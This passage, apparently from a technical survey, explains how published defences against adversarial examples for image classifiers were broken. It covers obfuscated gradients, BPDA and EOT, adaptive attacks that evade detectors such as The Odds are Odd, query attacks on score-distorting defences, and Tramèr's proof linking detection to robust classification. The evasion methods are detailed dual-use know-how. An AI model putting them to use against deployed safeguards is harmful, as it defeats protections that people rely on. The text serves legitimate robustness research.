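Suppose the true slope for one pixel is 1 and the defence adds normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 3. A single gradient then has the wrong sign 37% of the time. The average of 10 gradients has the wrong sign 15% of the time, and the average of 100 almost never does. The attack therefore needs up to 100 times as much computation, which is usually no obstacle for a white-box attacker.

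**Vanishing or exploding gradients** arise when a defence runs the input through a long loop, such as one that gradually pulls an image towards the kind the model saw in training. To differentiate through the loop, an attacker multiplies one factor per pass. Fifty factors of 0.5 shrink the gradient by a factor of about a thousand trillion, and fifty factors of 1.5 enlarge it more than 600 million times.

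Here the attacker can use reparameterisation. She searches only among inputs that the loop would leave alone. Formally, she writes the input as $x = h(z)$, with a differentiable function $h$ for which

$$g(h(z)) = h(z) \quad \text{for all } z$$

She can then follow the gradient of $f(h(z))$ with respect to $z$ and ignore the loop. In the two-feature model, suppose the defence moves every input to the nearest point at which the features add up to 0.5. All such points have the form $h(z) = (z,\ 0.5 - z)$, and the score there is $2z - (0.5 - z) = 3z - 0.5$. The attacker starts at the original input, where $z = 0.3$, and lowers $z$ until it drops below about 0.167, where the answer flips. Each feature changes by about 0.133, the same amount she needed before the defence.

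### Nine defences at one conference

Athalye and colleagues tried these techniques on defences from the 2018 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading machine-learning conference. They examined all nine accepted papers that claimed white-box robustness without a proof. One of these, on a measure called local intrinsic dimensionality, offered a way to detect adversarial examples rather than a full defence. Seven of the nine relied on obfuscated gradients, and the researchers judged that their attacks defeated six of those completely and one partly.

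| Defence | Images | Limit on the change | Kind of obfuscated gradient | Accuracy left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | CIFAR-10 | 0.031 per pixel | Shattered | 0% |
| Input transformations | ImageNet | 0.005 on average | Shattered, partly stochastic | 0% |
| Local intrinsic dimensionality | CIFAR-10 | 0.031 per pixel | Shattered | 5% |
| Stochastic activation pruning | CIFAR-10 | 0.031 per pixel | Stochastic | 0% |
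| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet | 0.031 per pixel | Stochastic | 0% |
| PixelDefend | CIFAR-10 | 0.031 per pixel | Vanishing | 9% |
| Defense-GAN | MNIST (digits) | 0.005 on average | Vanishing | 55% |
| Adversarial training (Mądry and colleagues) | CIFAR-10 | 0.031 per pixel | None | 47% |
| Cascade adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | 0.015 per pixel | None | 15% |

"On average" means the root-mean-square change over all pixels. The rows aren't a ranking, because the datasets and limits differ, and digits are much easier to defend than photographs.

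Several of the original tests had failed for reasons that are easy to see afterwards. Stochastic activation pruning, which randomly switches off some of a network's units, had been tested with a single gradient step based on a single random draw. Averaging over ten draws and taking many steps reduced its accuracy to 0%. The paper that proposed random resizing and padding reported 32.8% accuracy against an attack that used a small, fixed set of resizing patterns. It called an attack on a larger choice of patterns "computationally impossible". There are about 12,500 patterns, but an attacker who draws a few new ones at each step doesn't need to try them all. EOT reduced the accuracy to 0%, even when Athalye and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if it worked ten times out of ten.

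PixelDefend had claimed 46% and likewise dismissed an attack on the whole system as too difficult, because of vanishing gradients and the amount of computation needed. Athalye and colleagues used BPDA to avoid the difficult gradient calculation.

Defense-GAN partly succeeded. It replaces each input with a similar image from a generative network before classifying it. By searching only among images that this network can produce, the researchers found adversarial examples that a perfect version of the defence would leave unchanged, reducing its accuracy to 0%. This attack fails against the real defence, which finds replacement images imprecisely. A second attack, using BPDA, succeeded on 45% of images, leaving 55% accuracy. That remaining accuracy results from the imprecision, so a better attack might well lower it.

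The detector is a clearer example of weak testing than of a hidden gradient. Athalye and colleagues list it under shattered gradients, but they beat it with high-confidence adversarial examples made for the undefended classifier, without taking the detector into account.

The two defences without obfuscated gradients both train the model on attacks, and the claims made for them held up. Mądry and colleagues had already run all the checks for obfuscated gradients that Athalye and colleagues recommend. The paper on the cascade method had used a strong attack and reported a correspondingly modest figure.

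Adding an obfuscating defence to adversarial training could make a model less robust. Thermometer encoding with adversarial training had a claimed accuracy of 80% under attack, but the BPDA attack reduced this to 30%, below the 47% of adversarial training alone. The model had trained against a weak attack designed for the encoding, so it did not learn to resist a strong one.

Seven out of nine is a real rate because this study covered all the eligible papers from one conference, whereas Tramèr's team chose the defences behind its result of thirteen out of thirteen. The sample is still limited to a single year of that conference, and it leaves out two defences with proofs and one that claimed only black-box security.

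### k-Winners-Take-All

Most of these defences had ruined the gradient more or less by accident, but k-Winners-Take-All, published in 2020, did it on purpose. After each layer of a network, it keeps the *k* largest values and sets the others to zero. If a layer produces (5.00, 4.99, 1.00) and *k* is 1, the result is (5.00, 0, 0). A tiny change to the input might lower the first value to 4.98, which would make the result (0, 4.99, 0) and give every later layer a completely different input.

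The defence's claimed accuracy on CIFAR-10, against attacks that could change each pixel by at most 8/255, was 13.1% for an ordinary network with this change and 50.0% for one that also had adversarial training. Tramèr and colleagues chose this defence because it contradicted the accepted view that hiding gradients can't work.

Tramèr and colleagues doubted the original test before they ran anything. Its attacks took only 20 to 40 steps and started once per image, though repeated starts can often lower accuracy by ten percentage points or more. Some of the attacks minimised a different measure of change from the one in the claim. The black-box test attacked a separately trained copy of the model and applied the results to the original. The defence paper calls this the strongest black-box attack, but Tramèr and colleagues disagree, because two networks with the same design can differ a great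 deal internally. Even the best attacks of this kind typically succeed less than half the time, so they usually can't refute a claim of less than about 50% accuracy. The claims here were 13.1% and 50.0%.

Their first experiment ran PGD for 400 steps. The objective jumped up and down without improving on average, and the attack seemed to find adversarial examples by luck. Next they plotted the model's margin, the gap between the correct class's logit and the next highest, while moving an image in a random direction by up to 0.1%. Even over this distance, the margin formed a series of plateaus with sudden jumps between them. The gradient gives only the slope of the current plateau and misses the jumps, which account for most of the change in the margin.

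Since the trouble was local, they looked at a wider neighbourhood. At each step they estimated the average slope around the current input from 20,000 random perturbations $\delta_j$, in pairs of opposite sign:

$$g(x) \propto \sum_{j=1}^{10{,}000} \big[\nabla_x L(x+\delta_j,\, y) + \nabla_x L(x-\delta_j,\, y)\big]$$

The perturbations came from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 8/255, equal to the attacker's limit, so the average covered many plateaus. After 100 steps, accuracy was 0% for the ordinary network and 0.16% for the adversarially trained one. This took about two million gradient calculations per image, about 50,000 times as many as a 40-step attack, but an attacker with her own copy of the model can run that many.

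As with thermometer encoding, the network learned almost nothing from adversarial training, because the hidden gradient kept the training attack from finding real adversarial examples. Tramèr and colleagues suggest that the jagged surface may even create adversarial examples where the original model had none.

### Five warning signs, and a defence that showed none

Athalye and colleagues list five results that should make a tester suspect a hidden gradient:

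- A one-step attack does better than one with many steps.
- A black-box attack does better than a white-box attack.
- An attack with no limit on the change succeeds less than 100% of the time.
- Random sampling, with 100,000 or more tries, finds adversarial examples that gradient attacks miss.
- Raising the limit on the change does not raise the success rate.

None of these signs should appear if the white-box attack is working properly. For instance, a white-box attacker can do everything a black-box attacker can, so one who does worse has chosen a bad method. Thermometer encoding showed this sign in its original results. The combined defence kept 80% accuracy against the white-box attack but only 67% against adversarial examples made using another model.

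The second sign is also a reason to run black-box attacks on defences said to be robust to white-box attacks. *Beware the Black-Box* (Mahmood, van Dijk and Gurevin, 2020) tested nine defences, including k-Winners-Take-All, using attacks developed on a substitute model trained on the defended model's answers. Seven of the nine improved on an undefended network by less than 25%. Tramèr and colleagues consider such transfer attacks weak, so the true improvements may be smaller still.

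Other researchers soon turned the five signs into a test, and argued that a defence showing none of them did not depend on hidden gradients. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) gave a counterexample in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*. Their example was Parametric Noise Injection, which adds random noise to a network's weights or internal values and learns during training how much to add. According to the paper that introduced it, this defence shows none of the five signs.

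Popovic and colleagues used adversarial training on ImageNet photographs to train networks with and without the noise, then attacked them with ten-step PGD. In one comparison, with a limit of 4/255, the network without noise kept 50.9% accuracy and the one with noise kept 60.6%. When the attacker averaged gradients over 25 draws of the noise, the noisy network's accuracy fell to 44.5%, so the noise had made the network easier to attack while appearing to protect it. The same was true of all 16 noisy networks they tested with PGD, although several kept a small advantage against a one-step attack with averaging.

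One counterexample refutes the claim that passing the checklist rules out hidden gradients. It doesn't contradict the original list, since Athalye and colleagues had written that the signs might not cover every case. A tester who sees one of the signs still knows that something is wrong. Popovic and colleagues recommend adding EOT to the test, and admit that some hidden gradients may still go undetected.

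### Distorting the scores that a black-box attacker sees

An attacker who can only query a model cannot compute its gradient, so she estimates it from the scores the model returns. Square Attack, one of the strongest methods, changes a randomly chosen square of the image and keeps the change if it shrinks the correct class's lead over the runner-up. It often needs only about a hundred queries against an undefended classifier. A defender can make such attacks harder by returning distorted scores.

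Several defences of this kind keep the model's top answer the same and change only the scores. This preserves accuracy, but every adversarial example still fools the model. Attackers who use only the top answer are unaffected, though their attacks usually need thousands of queries. These defences therefore only slow down attackers who rely on the scores. That may be useful to a company that can limit or monitor queries, but it doesn't make the model robust to white-box attacks.

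Sizhe Chen and colleagues published Adversarial Attack on Attackers (AAA) in 2022. Its simplest version, AAA-linear, divides the correct class's lead $L$ into intervals of length $\tau$ and reverses the slope within each:

$$L_{\text{shown}} = 2\lfloor L/\tau \rfloor \tau + \tau - L$$

where the half-brackets mean rounding down. With $\tau = 6$, a true lead of 4 appears as 2 and a true lead of 3 appears as 3. The attacker has made progress, but the score suggests that she has lost ground, so she discards the change. An attacker who knows this can simply keep the changes that seem to make things worse. Chen and colleagues therefore proposed a second version, AAA-sine, in which the displayed lead follows a wave with both rising and falling stretches, and claimed that it withstood adaptive attacks.

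Two independent teams have since tested that claim and found similar ways around it. In *Dashed Line Defense*, Fu, Guo and Luo (2026) let the attacker search for lower scores until she stops making progress, then for higher scores until she gets stuck again, and keep alternating. On 1,000 ImageNet photographs, with 2,500 queries for each, this reduced the accuracy of one AAA-sine model from 61.7% to 41.5%. In *Random Logit Scaling*, Dashtbani, Dousti Gandomani and Sadeghzadeh (2026) use a version called the Pendulum attack, which changes direction after a set number of failures in a row. On CIFAR-10, with up to 10,000 queries, it raised Square Attack's success rate against AAA-sine from 45.8% to 81.4%. The two sets of figures aren't comparable, but both show that AAA-sine is much weaker than its developers' tests suggested. It retained some value, since successful Pendulum attacks took 2,946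 queries on average, against 115 for successful plain Square Attacks.

Each team also proposed a replacement. Fu and colleagues' Dashed Line Defense cuts every interval into narrow bands, which alternate between two formulas. With their settings, a true lead $L$ between 0 and 6 appears as either

$$1.8 + 0.7L \quad \text{or} \quad 1.8 - 0.3L$$

depending on its band. Suppose the attacker reaches a true lead of 4, which appears as 0.6 under the second formula. A better candidate with a true lead of 3 would appear as 3.9 or 0.9. Both are higher than 0.6, so she rejects it whichever band it falls in, and she is stuck. If she looks for higher scores instead, the two formulas swap roles. Fu and colleagues prove that an attacker who always keeps the lower score has only a small chance of success, even with unlimited queries. The proof covers a randomised version of the defence and needs some assumptions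 about the model, and an attacker is free to use another rule.

They tried several tactics. Reversing direction no longer helped, and the defence kept 71.9% accuracy on a network called WideResNet. The most effective tactic was simulated annealing, which accepts some apparently worse candidates at first and fewer over time. It brought accuracy down to 60.9%. Fu and colleagues take the worst result for each defence and conclude that theirs is the strongest. But with no defence at all, simulated annealing still left the same network at 58.1%, while plain Square Attack left it at 1.6%. An attack this weak against an undefended network is a poor test of a defence, so the 60.9% may reflect the weakness of the tactic more than the strength of the defence.

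Dashtbani and colleagues' alternative, Random Logit Scaling, multiplies all the logits by a new random number for every query. When they attacked it using EOT, averaging ten answers for each candidate, the attack's success rate rose from 40.5% to 55.5%. With a much wider range of random numbers, it rose only from 36.3% to 42.5%. They acknowledge that an attacker with enough queries could average out the randomness.

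*Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (Javeri, Hezareh and colleagues, 2026) proposes the Gradient Confusion Defense, which calculates the true gradient for each query and then adjusts the returned probabilities so that the slope an attacker would infer points as far from the true gradient as possible. The defence uses no random numbers, so an attacker gains nothing by averaging repeated answers. In tests on ten CIFAR-10 images, the inferred direction was off by 25 to 28 degrees on average, compared with 8 to 10 degrees for AAA. By simple geometry, though, an attacker whose direction is 27 degrees off still makes about 89% of the progress she would make with the right one.

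Javeri and colleagues compared three defences on ImageNet using EOT and the Pendulum attack, and counted the more successful attack for each defence. The attacker succeeded on 40.5% of images against AAA, 36.2% against Random Logit Scaling and 30.1% against Gradient Confusion. There is reason to doubt the last figure, because neither attack was adapted to Gradient Confusion. The Pendulum attack is designed for AAA, while EOT is designed for random defences and only wastes queries on one that always gives the same answer, as Gradient Confusion does. In the paper's main results, plain Square Attack did better than both against Gradient Confusion on the same model, succeeding on 33.8% of images. The researchers also stopped every attack after 1,000 queries, about a third of what a successful Pendulum attack on AAA had needed on average in the earlier CIFAR-10 test.

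The comparison isn't an independent test of Random Logit Scaling either, because AmirMahdi Sadeghzadeh is an author of both papers. The comparison also leaves out Dashed Line Defense. Of the claims in these three papers, only the weakness of AAA-sine is supported by tests from separate teams. The figures for the three newer defences come from people with a stake in at least one of them.

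## Attacks that pursue the wrong objective

A gradient attack can fail even when nothing is wrong with the gradient. Success is yes or no, which gives the attacker no gradient to follow, so the attacker maximises a substitute called the attack objective. If that objective is highest at inputs that don't fool the system, even a perfect optimiser will end at one of those inputs.

Tramèr and colleagues call an objective consistent if a higher value always means a stronger attack. They list five of the thirteen defences they broke in 2020 as cases where consistency mattered.

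### A perfect optimiser with a bad objective

One of the five, asymmetrical adversarial training, uses a separate network for each class. Each network is trained to give high scores to images of its class and low scores to attacked images of other classes. In one version, the model picks the class with the highest score and rejects the image if that score is below a threshold. The defence's developers wrote an attack that maximised the highest score among the wrong classes.

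Suppose a photograph of a cat scores 5 for "cat" and 2 for "dog", and the threshold for accepting an image is 3. One change raises both scores by 4, to 9 and 6. The objective, which here is the "dog" score, rises to 6, but the model still classifies the image as a cat. Another change lowers "cat" to 3.5 and raises "dog" to 4. The objective is lower, at 4, but the model classifies the image as a dog and accepts it. An optimiser that perfectly maximised the objective would choose the first change, so the attack would fail.

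Tramèr and colleagues instead targeted one wrong class at a time. Their attack raises the target's score relative to the highest-scoring other class until the target is slightly ahead, and only then raises the target's own score to pass the threshold. They ran it for every wrong class and kept the best result. On CIFAR-10, with changes of up to 8/255 per pixel and a 5% false-alarm rate, the attack reduced robust accuracy from 55% to 37%. In a second version of the defence, an ordinary classifier picks the label and only that label's network checks it. The developers' attack could optimise against the network for a different wrong label from the one the classifier picked. A targeted attack reduced accuracy from 30% to 11%.

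The researchers had expected this defence to survive because it was simple and its developers seemed to have tested it properly. They doubt that the remaining accuracy would fall much further, since doubling the number of steps and restarting ten times lowered it by only one more percentage point.

An inconsistent objective can still work, so a tester only has to question it when the attack fails. EMPIR, another of the thirteen, takes a majority vote among three networks that calculate with different numerical precision. An attacker needs to fool only two of them, but Tramèr and colleagues began with a cruder objective based on the average of all three. That attack reduced accuracy to 1.5%, so they didn't try a better objective.

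### Ten detectors

It is especially easy to choose a bad objective against a detector, because the attacker must both fool the classifier and avoid being flagged. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) tested ten detection methods from seven papers, first with a strong attack that ignored the detector and then with one adapted to it.

For detectors that were themselves neural networks, they merged classifier and detector into one classifier with an extra class, "adversarial". The merged classifier, $G$, keeps the original logits for the ordinary classes. If $m(x)$ is the highest of them and $d(x)$ is the detector's score, positive when it flags the input, the logit of the extra class is

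$$\big(1 + d(x)\big)\, m(x)$$

Suppose the highest original logit is 10. If the detector's score is 0.5, the extra class gets a logit of 15 and $G$ outputs that class, but if the score is −0.5, the extra class gets 5 and $G$ outputs an ordinary class. An attack that makes $G$ output a particular wrong class among the ordinary ones therefore fools both the classifier and the detector. Carlini and Wagner chose this formula because its values stay on roughly the same scale as ordinary logits. Their attack uses a single constant to balance success against the size of the change, and no constant works well if the objective varies by several orders of magnitude.

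The table gives the size of a change as the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. Without a detector, an attack on the digit classifier needed an average change of 2.05.

| Method | What it looked for or relied on | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Extra class | Resemblance to known attacks, learned by the classifier itself | Attack always succeeded; change on digits rose to 2.26 |
| Separate network | Resemblance to known attacks | Attack always succeeded; change on digits rose to 2.31 |
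| Inner-layer network | Unusual activity inside the classifier | Beaten; change on CIFAR-10 rose from 0.169 to 0.227 |
| Components of the image | Variation in directions where natural images hardly vary | Attack left those directions alone |
| Fewer components | Discarding those directions before classifying | Less robust than an ordinary convolutional network |
| Components of inner layers | Unusual statistics inside the classifier | First stage caught 62% of attacked digits with 37% false alarms, though the attack ignored it |
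| Batch test | Whether a whole set of images differed from natural ones | Missed a set of 100 attacked digits |
| Density estimate | Distance from training images of the same class, measured in the last hidden layer | Change on digits rose to 3.81; useless on CIFAR-10 |
| Dropout | Answers that vary when units are switched off at random | Attack succeeded 98% of the time; change on digits rose to 3.68 |
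| Blurring | Attacks that disappear when the image is blurred | No larger change needed |

Six of the ten defences did much worse than their developers had believed, even when the attacker did not try to evade them. The inner-layer network, for example, caught 99% of simple attacks. When Carlini and Wagner tested it against a stronger attack, the best version they could train caught 81%, with a false alarm rate of 28%.

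Some detectors relied on a real difference that had little to do with adversarial examples themselves. The detector based on image components relied on the border pixels of the digit images, which are nearly always exactly black and which standard attacks make slightly lighter. CIFAR-10 photographs have no such border, so the difference disappeared there. The density estimate failed on CIFAR-10 because, in 80% of cases, the adversarial example looked more typical of its new class than the original image had looked of its own.

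Dropout was the hardest of the ten methods to defeat, and the only one Carlini and Wagner considered "not completely broken". When they merged it with the classifier as before, it still caught 60% of their attacks. The objective was consistent, but gradient descent could not optimise it because the measure of variation depended on probabilities rather than logits and varied too much in size. They then fixed the random choice of units to drop in several different ways, producing several ordinary networks, and looked for an image that fooled all of them. Such an image gets nearly the same wrong answer whichever units are off, so there is little variation to detect. On CIFAR-10 this attack needed changes about five times as large as usual, though people still couldn't see them.

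### The Odds are Odd

Two years later, Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann (2019), in *The Odds are Odd*, proposed a detector based on how a model's scores change when noise is added to an image. They argued that common attacks find changes that fit one image too closely, so random noise partly undoes them and pushes the scores back towards the true class. They reported detecting 99% of PGD attacks on CIFAR-10 with a false alarm rate under 1%, and wrote that even an attacker who knew about the detector could not evade it.

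Let $y$ be the class that the model predicts, $i$ another class, $z(x)$ the logits and $\delta$ random noise. Leaving out a rescaling step, the detector measures how much class $i$ gains on class $y$ when noise is added. Tramèr and colleagues split this quantity into two parts:

$$\bar{\Delta}_{y,i}(x) = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{\delta}\big[z(x+\delta)_i - z(x+\delta)_y\big]}_{s_1:\ \text{sensitivity to noise}} + \underbrace{z(x)_y - z(x)_i}_{s_2:\ \text{confidence}}$$

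The detector flags the image if the sum exceeds a threshold for any class $i$. $s_2$ is the predicted class's lead without noise, and $s_1$ is minus its average lead with noise. These invented numbers, with a threshold of 3, show how different images fare:

| Image | Lead without noise ($s_2$) | Average lead with noise | $s_1$ | Sum | Flagged? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 8 | 7 | −7 | 1 | No |
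| Attacked with PGD | 40 | 25 | −25 | 15 | Yes |
| Attacked with PGD averaged over noise | 40 | 35 | −35 | 5 | Yes |
| Attacked with the smallest possible change | 0.1 | −4 | 4 | 4.1 | Yes |
| Attacked by matching a normal image | 8 | 7 | −7 | 1 | No |

PGD keeps changing the image after the answer has flipped, because its objective rewards confidence, so the final image has an abnormally large $s_2$. An attack that looks for the smallest successful change stops just across the boundary between two classes. The resulting image has a tiny $s_2$, but a little noise is enough to move it back across the boundary, so its $s_1$ is large. Roth and colleagues had also tested PGD with expectation over transformation, which averages over the noise. This makes the image less sensitive to noise but does not reduce its excess confidence.

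A successful attack needs an image with ordinary confidence and ordinary resistance to noise. Tramèr and colleagues took a normal image $x_t$ from another class and used PGD to make the attacked image's logits match it, by minimising

$$\|z(x') - z(x_t)\|_2^2$$

They give the claimed detection rate for changes of up to 8/255 as 71.4%. The matching attack fooled the classifier every time, and a detector using one source of noise caught 17% of the attacked images. With ten sources it caught only 10%, because a detector that runs more checks must relax each one to avoid extra false alarms. When the researchers averaged the matching objective over the noise, the detection rate fell to 0%. Roth and colleagues had gained little from averaging because they had applied it to the wrong objective.

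Hosseini, Kannan and Poovendran independently found almost the same attack in *Are Odds Really Odd?* (2019). Their attack made an image's logits match the average logits of normal images of the target class, both with and without noise. When the detector was set to flag 5% of normal images, it flagged at most 2.2% of attacked ones.

Hosseini and colleagues also tried to repair the detector. They trained a small neural network on the logits of these new attacks, and it caught 62.7% of them. When they attacked that network too, the detection rate fell to 1.7%. They then retrained a detector over many rounds against fresh attacks, and it ended up catching 2.9%. They conclude that no statistics of the logits can reveal adversarial examples, but their experiments used one ordinary network on CIFAR-10, which is weak evidence for such a broad claim. Tramèr and colleagues point out that matching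 logits is harder when the classifier has had adversarial training, and leave open how well the detector would work with such a model.

An attack can also get past a detector of this kind without matching. *Turning a Weakness into a Strength*, another of the thirteen defences, rejects an image if noise changes the model's output too much or if PGD needs too many steps to change the answer. Its developers had attacked it using an objective with four terms, which are hard to satisfy all at once. Tramèr and colleagues made a highly confident adversarial example, blended it with the original image and searched for a mixture that passed both checks. Accuracy fell to 0% on CIFAR-10 and below 1% on ImageNet, and the detector caught none of the attacks.

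### A complicated defence with one important part

The generative classifier among the thirteen uses three networks. For each possible class, it draws ten random codes for the image and uses each code to reconstruct the image and its label. It then adds up the error in the image, the error in the label, and two probabilities of the code. It chooses the class with the best total, and a detector rejects images whose class probabilities look unusual.

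Standard attacks on the total made little progress. They failed to bring accuracy to zero even at a limit of 0.5 on digits, where a working attack should always succeed, so Tramèr and colleagues suspected the attacks were at fault. PGD with more steps didn't help, but a few thousand random guesses per image cut accuracy on digits below 50%. They then found that the model misclassified even unchanged digits 5% to 10% of the time because of its random draws, so an attacker could submit the same image repeatedly until the model got it wrong.

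To find more reliable attacks, they compared the four terms across classes. Three hardly varied, so the fourth, the label error, decided nearly every answer. The original attacks had targeted the sum of all four. Running PGD against the label error alone, with 100 random codes instead of ten to steady the gradient, brought accuracy below 5% on both digits and CIFAR-10.

The detector caught only 20% of these attacks on digits and 10% on CIFAR-10, although the attack wasn't designed to evade it. Minimising the detector's own measure was slow and didn't work. On CIFAR-10, the defence feeds its networks features from an ordinary pre-trained network, so the researchers altered images until their features matched those of a normal image from another class. This fooled both the classifier and the detector every time. On digits, each adversarial example worked in about 90% of runs, and this rose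 to 100% when the researchers held the random draws fixed.

### Combining weak defences

If no single detector is good enough, a defender might combine several and hope that an attacker can't evade them all. *Adversarial Example Defenses* (He, Wei and colleagues, 2017) tested three such combinations, two of which their inventors had designed as combinations.

Feature squeezing compares the model's answers on the original image, a version with fewer colours and a smoothed version. Reducing the colours should remove small changes to many pixels, and smoothing should remove large changes to a few. Fooling an undefended digit classifier took an average change of 1.38. Colour reduction alone raised this to 3.86, and the full combination raised it to 4.76. On CIFAR-10, the combination needed a change of only 0.601, compared with 0.945 for colour reduction alone. An image that gets past the combination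 should normally also fool a classifier that sees only the reduced colours, so the combination should need at least as large a change. The most likely explanation is that the attack on colour reduction alone missed smaller changes that would have worked, so 0.945 overstates that component's strength.

The "specialists+1" defence combines a general classifier with specialists trained on classes that attacks often confuse. An attack by He and colleagues summed the attack objectives of all the networks that could vote for the target class. It found adversarial digits on which all of those networks agreed, though this required an 81% larger change.

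For the third combination, they joined three of the detectors from Carlini and Wagner's study: the separate network, the inner-layer network and the density estimate. The system rejected an image if any of the three flagged it, so the attacker had to replace the detector's score in $G$ with the highest of the three scores. The average change needed on CIFAR-10 rose from 0.11 to 0.18, which is still invisible.

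He and colleagues then made attacks against one detector at a time and tried them on the others:

| Attack made against | Fooled separate network | Fooled inner-layer network | Fooled density estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate network | 100% | 43% | 96% |
| Inner-layer network | 51% | 100% | 92% |
| Density estimate | 21% | 18% | 100% |

An attacker who had beaten either network could get past the density estimate with almost no extra effort, so adding it to the other two helped very little. The two networks had less overlap, but an attacker who had beaten one had still done about half the work of beating the other. Combining defences made attacks somewhat harder in most of these tests, but the gains were small because the components shared weaknesses. Three cases are too few to rule out that a better-chosen combination would work better.

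### Thirteen claims and what was left of them

The table lists the results for all thirteen defences that Tramèr and colleagues attacked. Figures are robust accuracy unless marked otherwise. Limits are the largest change allowed per pixel on a scale from 0 to 1, so 0.031 is the common limit of 8/255.

| Defence | Test | Claimed | Left after the new attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| k-Winners-Take-All | CIFAR-10, 0.031 | 13.1%; 50.0% with adversarial training | 0%; 0.16% |
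| The Odds are Odd | CIFAR-10, 0.031 | 71.4% of attacks detected | 0% detected |
| Generative classifier | CIFAR-10, 0.031; digits, 0.3 | No single figure | 0%; about 10% |
| Sparse Fourier transform | Digits, any change to a few pixels | Over 75% with 55 pixels changed | Typical attack changes 14.8 pixels (15 if undefended) |
| Rethinking Softmax Cross Entropy | CIFAR-10, 0.031 | 24% under a standard attack | Under 0.5% |
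| Error-correcting codes | CIFAR-10, 0.031 | 57% | Under 5% |
| Ensemble diversity | CIFAR-10, 0.01 | 48.4% | 0% |
| EMPIR | CIFAR-10 | 13.5% at 0.1 | 1.5% at 0.031 |
| Temporal dependency | Speech recognition, no limit | No single figure | 0%; typical change 46 units (41 if undefended) |
| Mixup inference | CIFAR-10, 0.031 | About 57% | 43.9% (42.5% if undefended) |
| ME-Net | CIFAR-10, 0.031 | 35%; 50% with adversarial training | 15%; 32% |
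| Asymmetrical adversarial training | CIFAR-10, 0.031 | 30%; 55% | 11%; 37% |
| Turning a Weakness into a Strength | CIFAR-10; ImageNet | No single figure | 0%; under 1% |

Each row has its own units and limits, so the table doesn't rank the defences. The "claimed" figures for ME-Net come from a rerun of its developers' attack, which agreed with their published results.

Most of the accuracy in the last column comes from models with some form of adversarial training. Mixup inference blends each input with other images before classifying it. Its 43.9% accuracy is almost exactly what the underlying adversarially trained network achieves without blending. ME-Net discards random pixels and reconstructs the image. With adversarial training it kept 32% accuracy, less than the 40% or more that adversarial training gives on its own.

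Tramèr and colleagues say that some versions of these techniques may make models more robust, but that anyone who claims this needs a strong adaptive attack to back it up. In ME-Net, for example, learning from damaged pictures seems to have made the network slightly more robust. When Tramèr's team removed the reconstruction step and attacked the bare network, they couldn't get its accuracy below 10%, although its training had included no attacks.

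### Why detection is nearly as hard as classification

Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proved that detecting adversarial examples is equivalent to classifying them correctly, apart from the amount of computation and a factor of two in the size of the change. Developers had often turned to detectors because detection seemed easier.

In the proof, a detector is robust on an image at distance ε if it labels the original correctly and either correctly labels or rejects every changed version within ε. The proof also assumes that distances obey the triangle inequality, meaning that the direct distance between two images is never longer than the distance through a third.

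Given such a detector, Tramèr builds a classifier that never rejects anything. For an input $\hat{x}$, it works as follows:

1. Run the detector. If it accepts $\hat{x}$, return its label.
2. If it rejects $\hat{x}$, search all inputs within ε/2 of $\hat{x}$ for one that the detector accepts, and return that input's label.
3. If there is none, return a random label.

Suppose an attacker has moved the original image $x$ by at most ε/2 to reach $\hat{x}$. The search in step 2 must find something, because $x$ itself lies within ε/2 of $\hat{x}$ and the detector accepts it. The search might find some other accepted input $x'$, but then

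$$d(x, x') \le d(x, \hat{x}) + d(\hat{x}, x') \le \tfrac{\varepsilon}{2} + \tfrac{\varepsilon}{2} = \varepsilon$$

The detector is robust out to ε, so it correctly labels any input it accepts within that distance. The new classifier is therefore robust at ε/2 on every image where the detector is robust at ε. For example, suppose inputs are points on a line, the original is at 0 and ε is 1. The detector accepts points up to 0.3 with the correct label and rejects everything from there to 1. If an attacker moves the input to 0.5, the detector rejects it. The classifier then searches between 0 and 1, finds an accepted point, such as 0.2, and returns the correct label. Similarly, in coding theory, a code that can detect a certain number of errors can correct half as many.

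The construction also works in reverse. A classifier robust at ε/2 becomes a detector robust at ε if it rejects every input within ε/2 of a point it classifies differently. However, this detector may reject more normal images, which can lower its accuracy on them to the classifier's robust accuracy.

Nobody could run either construction exactly on a large neural network, because searching all the inputs around an image is computationally intractable, so a good detector doesn't provide a practical robust classifier. Tramèr uses the result as a plausibility check. The construction needs no training data beyond what the detector used, and researchers know of no way to gain robustness from extra computation alone. The evidence he cites suggests that a lack of data is what limits robustness. On CIFAR-10, for example, adversarial training reaches 100% robust accuracy on the training images but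 does much worse on new ones. He concludes that a claim about a detector should surprise us as much as the equivalent claim about a classifier. That conclusion is a judgement about the state of research, not part of the proof, and a method that gained robustness from extra computation at test time would undermine it.

Tramèr applied the check to 14 published detectors, and 12 implied classifiers far better than any known. One was reported to have 75% accuracy on CIFAR-10 for changes of size 2.9, measured as in Carlini and Wagner's study. This implies a classifier with the same accuracy at size 1.45, where the best known classifier had 30%. Another was reported to work on images of digits for changes up to a limit larger than the average distance between a digit and the nearest image of a different digit. Most developers had tested only against fixed attacks. Tramèr reads their results as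 claims about the worst case, which some may not have intended.

*The Odds are Odd* was one of the two detectors that passed. By his calculation, it claimed at least 66% at 8/255, and the best classifier at half that limit had 79%, so the claim didn't look suspicious. But an adaptive attack reduced its detection rate to 0%. The check can expose implausibly high claims, but it can miss false claims that are more modest.

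Defences with a mathematical proof fit the prediction well. The best proven classifier that Tramèr considered had 39% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 4/255, and a proven detector had 37% at 8/255. The theorem doesn't cover attacks that place a sticker on part of an image, because the usual measure of the sticker's size, the number of neighbouring pixels changed, violates the triangle inequality. It also doesn't apply to language model filters unless someone can define a suitable distance between a harmless prompt and an attack.

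## Training a system on the attacks already known

Most of the robust accuracy that survived the attacks described so far came from adversarial training. The defender attacks her own model while training it and teaches it the correct answers for the attacked inputs. Ordinary training looks for parameters that make the average loss on the training data small. Mądry and colleagues look for parameters that make the average worst-case loss small:

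$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\max_{\delta\in S} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\Big]$$

- $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters.
- $(x, y)$ is an input with its correct label, drawn from the data $D$.
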